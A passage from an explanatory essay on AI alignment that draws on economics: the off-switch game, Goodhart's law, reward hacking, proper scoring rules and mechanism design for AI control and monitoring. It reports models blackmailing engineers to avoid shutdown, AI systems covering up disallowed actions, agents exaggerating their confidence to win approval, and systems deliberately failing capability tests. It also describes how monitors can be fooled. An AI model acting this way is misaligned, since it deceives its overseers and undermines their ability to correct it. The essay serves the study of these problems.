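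$$\text{acting: } 2p-1 \qquad\qquad \text{waiting: } pq-(1-p)(1-q)=p+q-1,$$

so waiting is better only if $q>p$. A robot that is 90% sure, with a human who is right 80% of the time, expects 0.8 from acting and 0.7 from waiting, and it bypasses her. Sometimes it should. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, which is the paper's own example. But if the robot is wrong to be 90% sure, it has overruled the person who might have corrected it.

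The paper also derives the incentive to wait, $\Delta$, for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, so its slope $\pi'$ measures how closely her decisions follow the true value. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if $\Delta$ is positive. It has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the human is more reliable, and less reason when the expected value is high.

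Designers can't solve the problem by building in extreme doubt, because a robot with too little confidence gets little done, and this problem is worse when it has many actions to choose from. In the model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

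A more basic difficulty is that the robot in the game already aims at the human's true utility. If training instead leaves it certain that a proxy is correct, a human who presses the switch for good reasons will seem to be making a mistake, and the robot will have an incentive to stop her. The game therefore moves part of the specification problem from the reward function to the robot's initial beliefs, which designers also have to get right.

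### Implied terms

People get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk round a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. Lawyers would say the contract has implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries has no reason to avoid the vase.

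Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems learn to predict how the community would judge an action and count likely condemnation against it, as a person does. They think designers can't write the norms in themselves, because that is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, whether it is wrong to break a vase while moving boxes depends on the circumstances. The vase may be a sacred object, or the boxes may hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

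In 2018, getting a machine to recognize such norms was a big obstacle. Language models have since learned a lot about them from human writing, and could explain why the carrier should avoid the vase. Making a system act on that knowledge is harder. Designers also have to specify the right weight for predicted disapproval in the system's objective. A system that predicts disapproval but gives it no weight might use the prediction to hide the broken pieces.

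### Judgment where instructions run out

AI companies now rely on something like implied terms. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its own, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

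The Spec also allocates control. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what both allow. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), notes a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot cooperates only while it expects the human's judgment to be better than its own. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the revision similar in philosophy to the old version and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

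Anthropic has gone further in explaining its reasons, with a document introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that sets out what the company wants from its Claude models and why. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counted only seven absolute prohibitions in it, against at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh for itself. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to specifying values in plain text. They argue that it leaves open what a value is and how values support one another, so developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new settings. They also object to utility functions, which can record that somebody prefers honesty but not why. They propose representing values together with their justifications, though they admit that this is still mostly theoretical.

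There is some evidence that teaching models the reasons for good behaviour helps. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training this out of older Claude models. Training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate on one test from 22% to 15%. When the same examples included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

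They then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations raised the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and improved the model's results on a separate alignment assessment more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never used blackmail on the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

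Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases of Claude and other AI systems directing cyber exploits at real people and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Both accounts can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods generalize better than others on the tests they ran, and even the best may fail in situations less like the training data.

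## What goes wrong when a measure becomes a target?

A proxy can be accurate for years and then fail once somebody acts on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in the 1970s at the Bank of England, where the proxy was a measure of the quantity of money.

### British money in the 1970s

Until 1971 the Bank of England put ceilings on bank lending, and the main high-street banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the authorities abolished both and planned to steer lending and the money stock through interest rates. Their official index was M3, a broad measure of money that included interest-bearing bank deposits. Goodhart and a colleague had found no statistical sign that the ceilings affected M3, so the Bank suggested to the Treasury that removing them would have little effect on it.

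In six months of 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, far faster than past experience implied. Under the cartel, the gap between the rates banks charged borrowers and those they paid depositors had never changed, so the old data gave no evidence of what would happen if it did. Once the banks could compete, they raised deposit rates and kept loans cheap. A company that could borrow at 9% and deposit the money at 10% made a profit, and each such loan increased both lending and M3 without any change in real business. One of the Bank's tools for restraining credit narrowed the gap further, which made the problem worse. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to its predicted path. Before the reform, Goodhart had recommended concentrating on M1, but the authorities did not switch.

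Other countries had similar trouble. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart writes that each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, with the worst failures among the measures that countries had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. He meant the remark as a joke, based on limited observation.

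Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, complained that central banks had come to almost ignore money, even though fast monetary growth could still warn them of trouble. A measure that makes a bad target can still be a useful indicator as long as nobody is targeting it.

### Lucas, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy cannot be used to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart regards this as the core of his law, though he credits Lucas with a deeper analysis. He thinks his law is a little broader, since officials who set a target also change their behaviour. They want to announce success, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures.

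According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more a society relies on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a test makes the scores less informative and teaches less of everything else. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart and independently of him.

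The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It doesn't explain why the measure fails, so people now apply it to problems that have different causes and need different remedies.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

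*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Suppose an employer hires by test score, and each score $S$ is the candidate's true value $V$ plus an independent error $E$. If both follow bell curves with the same variance and an average of zero, a candidate who scores 4 is worth, on average,

$$E[V\mid S=4]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}\times 4=\tfrac12\times 4=2.$$

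The rest of the score is luck. The employer should still hire the top scorer, but expect half of what the score indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates this as the easiest variant to correct for, since the employer can discount the scores in advance. A commenter in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubted that such unavoidable error belongs under Goodhart's law, because the law implies that something goes wrong unexpectedly.

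Noise does more damage if a few errors are huge. If a clerk mistakenly adds 100 points to the score of a randomly chosen candidate, that candidate ranks first but is on average no better than anyone else. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which increasing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

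*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection reaches conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and too low beyond that. Damage predictions based on its readings would be accurate in ordinary weather but too low in a hurricane. Discounting for average error doesn't help, because the error changes in extreme conditions, where there are few observations.

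In *causal Goodhart*, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. For example, grades indicate learning, but students don't learn more when a teacher raises every grade. The intervention can also change the system, as when a developer covers a windy valley with windmills and slows the wind the plan depended on.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires other people with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Campbell's law closest to this variant.

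### Changed behaviour and overfitting

A statistical model overfits when it learns flukes in its training data along with the real pattern, so it scores well on that data and worse on new data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample. That is reasonable under Strathern's wording of the law, but Goodhart made a different claim.

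*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows the difference using a model with clean training data. Suppose a lender publishes a formula that adds 2 points to an applicant's credit score for every $1,000 of savings. The trouble and risk of exaggerating savings by $a$ thousand dollars are as bad for the applicant as losing $2a^2$ points. The applicant maximises $2a-2a^2$, which gives $a=0.5$, so everyone overstates their savings by $500 and raises their score by one point.

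Even with unlimited data and a correct formula, the lender's scores would still be a point too high. Testing the formula on more of the old data would not reveal the error, because the old applicants had no reason to exaggerate. Overfitting, in contrast, shrinks with more data, shows up in a test on new cases, and can occur even if nobody reacts to the formula.

The lender can correct the bias by deducting a point from everyone, if it knows how costly exaggeration is and everyone faces the same cost. But applicants must still exaggerate to get the score they deserve, so each loses the equivalent of half a point and gains nothing. Statisticians often shrink the weights in a formula to prevent overfitting, and smaller weights also make cheating less worthwhile. If savings earned 1 point per $1,000 instead of 2, the scores would be only a quarter of a point too high.

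The monetary targets may have suffered from both. A country that picks the measure with the best record is partly selecting for luck, so some decline in reliability was likely even if nobody had changed their behaviour. M3 also became less reliable for a reason Goodhart could trace. Banks were responding to new freedoms and their customers to new interest rates, and hardly any of them were trying to defeat a target.

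A reward function learned from limited data contains errors, and training an AI system on it changes the behaviour that it scores. The reward function can therefore pass every test on old examples and still score the new behaviour wrongly, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so developers need people to judge fresh samples of that behaviour.

### Rewarding part of a job

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only some of the work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages when employers could pay by results. Their example is a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills but not on curiosity or creative thinking.

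Suppose the teacher willingly works eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The pupils' benefit equals the hours she spends on basic skills multiplied by the hours she spends on thinking skills. The school asks for four of each, so the benefit is 16. If the school adds a bonus for test results, she earns extra for each hour on basic skills but not for hours on thinking skills. She may now work ten hours, but she spends them all on basic skills, and the benefit falls to 10 × 0 = 0. A smaller bonus would also move all her hours to basic skills, so the school does best to pay no bonus.

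That is an extreme case, because the teacher switches freely between the two kinds of work and the pupils need both. In general, the best bonus rate for the measured work, if the agent does some of each, is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of a little more measured and unmeasured work. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the agent's cost of effort, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator lowers the bonus if the agent dislikes risk ($r$) and the measure is noisy ($\sigma^2$). If a unit of measured work is worth 10 and displaces 0.8 units of unmeasured work worth 15 each, the numerator is 10 − 12 = −2. The bonus is then negative, so the principal should slightly discourage the measured work even though it is valuable.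 If the two kinds of work make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large sales bonus might lead a manager to neglect the building, but a franchisee bears the loss if its value falls. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage.

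The result depends on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus. If the teacher would do no work for her salary alone, the school would have to choose between drilling and no teaching.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. A system's work has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all $N$, with diminishing returns to each. The developer values quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The system behaves as if it gave that quality the weight

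$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real values, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, the system puts too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation misses. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, so developers can't eliminate it by patching.

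The loss may be small even though the theorem holds. In an example with two equally valuable qualities ($w=1$), the evaluation rewards only one, at $r=1$. Each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the effort budget is 10, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The ideal is 5 units of effort on each. The system instead spends 8 on the rewarded quality and 2 on the other, which lowers total quality from 4.47 to 4.24 (5%). If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it spends 9.9 and 0.1, and total quality is 23% below the ideal.

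The theorem holds the budget fixed, but training often makes a system more capable as well as redirecting its effort. If training raised the budget from 10 to 30, the system with $\lambda=0.5$ would spend 6 units on the neglected quality, more than the 5 that quality got under the ideal division of the smaller budget. The theorem compares the system with an ideal use of the same effort, so it doesn't imply that training leaves unmeasured qualities worse than before.

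Wang and Huang also propose an index, $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, that developers could use to predict distortions before releasing a system. They state that a quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1, meaning the evaluation rewards it below its true value. This is wrong in the simplest case. When $r$ is lowered to 0.5 in the example, the index for the rewarded quality is 0.75, yet the system still spends 6.9 units on it, well above the ideal 5. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with that of the other quality, which is 0.5 here.

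Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking grows without limit as agents gain tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each pair of tools can interact in its own way, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If each tool and each pair adds one quality, 10 tools create 55 and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050.

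The shrinking coverage is plausible, but the inference fails in their own model. If the evaluation covered nothing, every quality would have the weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$, and the system would divide its effort exactly as the developer wished. With equal values and rewards and $\lambda=0.5$, the system loses about 1% of attainable quality when the evaluation covers 50 of 55 qualities, 3.5% when it covers 500 of 5,050, and 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred. A real system might stop giving weight to unmeasured qualities as training went on, but the model holds $\lambda$ fixed.

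They also argue that one overall score covers only a single quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But the reward in their main model is one sum over $K$ qualities, and even a pass-or-fail test of whether a program runs can catch a mistake in the use of any pair of tools.

Measuring $\lambda$ is also hard. Wang and Huang propose comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation. If training has given the system a habit of writing overlong answers, it will write them in both conditions and appear to have a $\lambda$ of zero. The paper contains no experiment, but it makes the testable prediction that the same model should do worse on unevaluated qualities when it has more tools.

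### Optimising against a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured a version of the problem in 2022. Developers of chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Checking what people think of the results at every stage would mean paying for many more judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked how the results scored on the gold model.

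They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they started by $d$, the square root of a statistical quantity called the KL divergence. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

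where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, like the utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out as its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

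Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart for the fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model will then produce answers far longer than any that people had judged. Bell-curve noise alone can't explain the fall, because the candidate who scored 4 was worth less than the score suggested but still more than one who scored 3.

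Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, although below about 2,000 comparisons more data barely helped. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. Stopping early is fairly similar to Holmström and Milgrom's weak incentives, because it limits how far the system is optimized for an incomplete measure. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model $k$ times during training should add $\beta d\log k$ to the final score, if the curve kept its shape.

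The gold model made the experiment affordable but left out part of the problem, since people's judgments can differ from what they want. In an earlier experiment, for example, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for systems that could. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, a system gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by improving it, but they have only a partial proof.

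### Remedies in newer systems

Some later methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a known exploit, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so other exploits evidently remained.

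Practitioners describe the same pattern in agents. Wang and Huang quote Lin, the former lead of the Qwen language-model team, who wrote in March 2026 that reward hacking becomes "much more dangerous" once a model has useful tools. They also report that Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has each of the agent's failures recorded in standing instructions, which later feed into training. This fixes the failures people notice, but every new tool creates opportunities for new ones. These accounts come from people who build the systems, and they don't measure how often reward hacking occurs or how much the fixes reduce it.

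Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of a remedy more directly in experiments on older Claude models. Training on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and training on conversations about users' dilemmas raised the test score equally, but the conversations improved results on a separate alignment assessment more. Developers looking only at the test score would have missed this difference.

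## How could rules make honesty an AI's best strategy?

The school in Holmström and Milgrom's example could work out in advance how a bonus for test results would change the way a teacher spends her hours, and decide not to pay one. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such problems systematically. Economists start with the outcome somebody wants and look for rules that will lead people to bring it about while pursuing their own interests. They call such a set of rules a mechanism, and it determines outcomes and rewards based on what participants report and do.

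In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, someone who values a painting at $100 will bid less than that. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, she does best to bid exactly $100, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. With a lower bid, she might lose a painting she could have bought for less than $100, and with a higher one, she might have to pay more than $100. This second-price auction is incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by being honest and following the rules.

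AI developers also choose rules, such as reward functions, tests before release and limits on what a system may do. Mechanism design might help them get a system to reveal what it can do, how sure it is and what it is aiming for.

### Finding the incentives in a design

A designer first needs to know what the present rules encourage. One tool for this is the causal influence diagram, which shows each variable as a point and each direct causal effect as an arrow. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about students' test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Attendance also depends on student illness, which the lecturer can't influence.

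Carey and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can have an incentive to control a variable $X$ only if the arrows lead from the decision $D$ through $X$ to the utility $U$:

$$D\to\cdots\to X\to\cdots\to U.$$

Attendance lies on such a path, but illness does not. The definition behind the rule uses a thought experiment in which the lecture stays in person and only attendance changes, to what it would have been online. If this changes the expected test results, the decision matters through its effect on attendance. Under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way of doing so. The new rule excludes such cases because the path has to start at the decision.

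*Agent Incentives* (2021) applies the rule to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions. The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the users' original opinions predicts. The system then earns no reward for changing opinions, though its posts may still do so as a side effect.

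*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, points out that this kind of analysis doesn't require a full understanding of a system's internal workings. But it does require a correct diagram, because a designer who leaves out an arrow may miss an incentive. Even in a correct diagram, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not that it is strong.

### Paying for honest probabilities

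To get a system to share what it knows, a designer can reward accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability $p$ that something will happen, and later receives the score

$$1-(x-p)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely, and reports 0.7, expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting certainty would give her 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, so she would expect only 0.70. If her true belief is $q$, her expected score is

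$$1-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when she reports exactly what she believes.

Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. This one is a version of the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Many reasonable-looking rules lack the property. If the score were 1 minus the plain distance between $x$ and $p$, the same forecaster would expect to score 0.58 by being honest and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

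### When the report also decides what happens

A proper scoring rule can fail to reward honesty when the forecaster also cares how the forecast is used. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports its confidence and needs a human's approval before acting. Training rewards the agent both for accurate confidence, measured by the Brier score, and for the tasks it gets to carry out.

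Suppose the human approves any action with a reported chance of success of at least 80%, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent on the same scale as the score. An agent with a true chance of 75% loses 0.05² = 0.0025 by reporting 80% but gains 0.01 from approval, so it exaggerates. Every agent with a true chance between 70% and 80% does the same.

Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, always report its true confidence and always act without asking if some of the most useful actions fall below the confidence threshold for approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the threshold leads to a refusal. Their analysis of what the human should do is more informative. If she wants to approve actions with a true chance of at least 80%, she can raise the threshold to 90%. Agents with a true chance of 80% to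 90% then exaggerate to reach it. An agent at 79% does not, because exaggerating to 90% would lose it 0.11² = 0.0121 and gain it only 0.01. She therefore approves exactly the actions she wanted to, although many of the reports are false.

To set this threshold, she must know how much approval is worth to the agent. If it were worth more than 0.04, some agents below 80% would claim complete certainty, and no threshold could keep them out. She could also compare reported confidence with actual success rates, but that takes a lot of data. By the paper's formula, about 600 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points with a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting a five-point exaggeration takes four times as many.

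Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the reports honest. The agent could hand tasks below the threshold to a trusted person or system, but somebody would have to enforce this because the agent could still gain by exaggerating its confidence. Alternatively, a separate critic could report the confidence and be rewarded only for accuracy, but it would need to know as much about the agent's chances as the agent does. Either way, the agent no longer acts alone on the tasks where it is least sure.

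### The revelation principle

A designer could invent endless rules, far too many to check them all. The revelation principle makes the search manageable through a three-step argument.

1. Take any mechanism and work out how the participants would behave. For example, two people bid for a painting, the winner pays her own bid, and each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each does best to bid half her value if the other does the same.
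2. Add a mediator who asks each person for her value and bids half of it for her.
3. Check whether anyone gains by lying to the mediator. A lie only makes the mediator place a different bid, which the person could have placed herself, and half her value was already her best bid. So she tells the truth, and the auction ends as it would have without the mediator.

If a set of rules can achieve a result, an honest mechanism can therefore achieve it too, so the designer needs to search only among honest mechanisms. The principle doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

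The same trick works on the confidence threshold. The human could approve at 80% but score every report between 80% and 90% as if it were 90%. An honest report then earns the same score as an exaggerated one, so the agent gains nothing from a false report, and she approves the same actions as before. Lovén and colleagues' impossibility result still holds because they let the human choose the approval rule but not change the score.

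### Abilities that an AI can hide but not fake

Economists have extended the revelation principle to people who act as well as report. The mediator also recommends actions, and the rules have to make both honesty and obedience worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adapts this version to AI. The AI agent has preferences, abilities and information that the designer doesn't know. It first makes a report, which could be a test result or a record of behaviour during a trial period. The designer's rules then set its permissions and rewards, after which it learns more about the situation and acts. The rules also have to prevent combined deviations, in which an agent pretends to be less capable and then disobeys.

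They assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, a strong chess player can play like a weak one, but not the reverse. They also assume that if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Under these assumptions, the revelation principle still holds, because a false report to the mediator never lets an agent do anything it couldn't have done itself.

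The main example is easier to follow with money. Suppose an AI buys supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Only the AI can see the right amount. The human's loss is the square of the error, and the AI prefers to overspend by a fixed sum. If that sum is $20, the human's best spending limit is $80. The AI reaches this limit only when the right amount is between $60 and $100, and $80 is the average of that range. In general, the best limit is $100 minus the sum by which the AI prefers to overspend, as long as that sum is no more than $50.

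Now suppose there are two possible systems, one able to make purchases of up to $100 and the other only up to $80. If the stronger one overspends by $10 and the weaker one by $40, the human would like to set limits of $90 and $60 respectively. She can do this by giving the $90 limit only to a system that passes a test of ability. The stronger system has no reason to fail on purpose, since failing would get it the lower limit. The weaker one would prefer the $90 limit but can't pass. The test of ability therefore also screens for alignment, and the human does as well as if she could see each system's bias.

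If the biases are reversed, she would like to limit the stronger system to $60 and not limit the weaker one. But then the stronger system would do better by deliberately failing the test. To prevent this, she can't lower the limit as measured ability rises. If the two systems are equally likely, her best choice is therefore a single limit of about $71 for both, which makes the test useless. Her expected loss is about 11% higher than if she could tell the systems apart.

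Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. They also cover cases where bias first rises with ability and then falls. In those cases, systems of middling ability share a limit, while the most capable can prove their ability and get a looser one.

Whether evaluations work in this model depends on whether more capable systems are better or worse aligned. The designer must know which before she sets the rules, but safety researchers disagree about it. The solution also assumes that systems of equal ability have equal bias. If two equally able systems had different aims, a test of ability would not distinguish them.

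### Average bias and uncertainty

Bergemann and colleagues use the same framework to ask how much reducing uncertainty about a system's bias helps. Suppose every system is fully capable, and the human sets the best single limit. If a training method always produces systems that overspend by $30, her expected squared error is 540. If it produces systems that overspend by $20 or $40 with equal chance, the error is 549. When the average overspend is $10, the same uncertainty raises the error from 87 to 154. Reducing uncertainty helps more when the system is better aligned, because the human then gives it more freedom.

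Uncertainty about a system's bias can even help in this model when the average bias is above about a third of the range, because the limit restrains the worst systems and the better ones do more good than the average system would have. Bergemann and colleagues describe lower uncertainty as greater interpretability, but they are comparing training methods that produce different mixtures of systems. A tool that revealed the bias of one system would never hurt in their model, because the human could then set the right limit for that system.

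### Using one AI to discipline another

When nobody can check an answer directly, a designer may be able to check it against another system's answer. Bergemann and colleagues give a two-agent example that could describe two AI reviewers examining a program. Half of all programs are sound, and for these both reviewers see a clean test result. If a program is flawed, exactly one reviewer sees a warning. The human wants to approve sound programs and block flawed ones, but each reviewer prefers to approve.

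A reviewer who sees a warning knows that the other has a clean result. A reviewer with a clean result sees a two-thirds chance that the other has one too. Each report therefore implies a forecast of the other reviewer's report, which the human can score with a proper scoring rule. Under Bergemann and colleagues' rule, a reviewer with a clean result expects a score of 5/9 for honesty and 3/9 for lying, while a reviewer with a warning expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. The human also deducts whatever each reviewer gains from approving, and allows only the action that the two reports call for.

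They prove that a scheme like this can bring about any feasible behaviour, provided that agents with different private information hold different beliefs about one another. The designer must know those beliefs, and may have to make the scores very large to outweigh the gains from lying. Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. In the example, one reviewer could report a warning and the other a clean result, whatever they saw. Neither could gain by changing alone, and the human would block every program. Researchers have begun to test a related method, peer prediction, on language models.

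Another scheme makes agents with opposite biases compete. Suppose the human knows that one buyer overspends by as much as the other underspends, but she doesn't know the amount. She can base both rewards on the difference between what they spend. In equilibrium, this difference reveals their biases and the rewards correct for them. If each bias were $20, she could bring each buyer to within $2 of the right amount, or closer if she made the rewards more sensitive. The method depends on knowing how the two biases are related.

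Scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors judge more capable systems, raises a harder problem, because the supervisor may be biased too. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a weak monitor can detect a strong system's bias but doesn't know the right action. Suppose the monitor itself would like the buyer to overspend by $10. The human's expected squared error depends on how much power she gives the monitor:

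| What the monitor may do | Strong system overspends by $30 | Strong system is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system, or fix spending at $50 | 900 | 0 |
| Choose which amounts the system may spend | 633 | 27 |
| Set the system's rewards | 100 | 100 |

A powerful monitor corrects the strong system's bias but introduces its own. The human should therefore give the monitor more power when the strong system is more likely to be biased, and less when the monitor itself is more likely to be biased.

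She can do better still by letting the monitor choose only from a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corrects for a particular bias, so if the monitor truthfully reports a bias of $30, the system spends the right amount. The monitor would rather report $20, which would leave the system overspending by $10. To prevent this, each schedule also offers a bonus for spending $160, far above the normal range, or an amount equally far below it. The bonuses are just large enough to tempt the system when its preferred amount after the correction falls outside the normal range, which happens only if the monitor has misreported.

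If the monitor reports $20, the system jumps to $160 whenever the right amount is above $90. The monitor's expected squared error is then about 303, compared with 100 if it tells the truth. So the monitor tells the truth, and the strong system does exactly what the human wants. She only needs to know that the monitor's bias is no more than $10 in either direction.

This result is fragile because the monitor has to know the strong system's bias exactly. If the monitor misjudged that bias by $5, the system would choose an absurd amount 5% of the time. A real designer would also have to be willing to reward actions she never wants to see.

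### Commitment and free rewards

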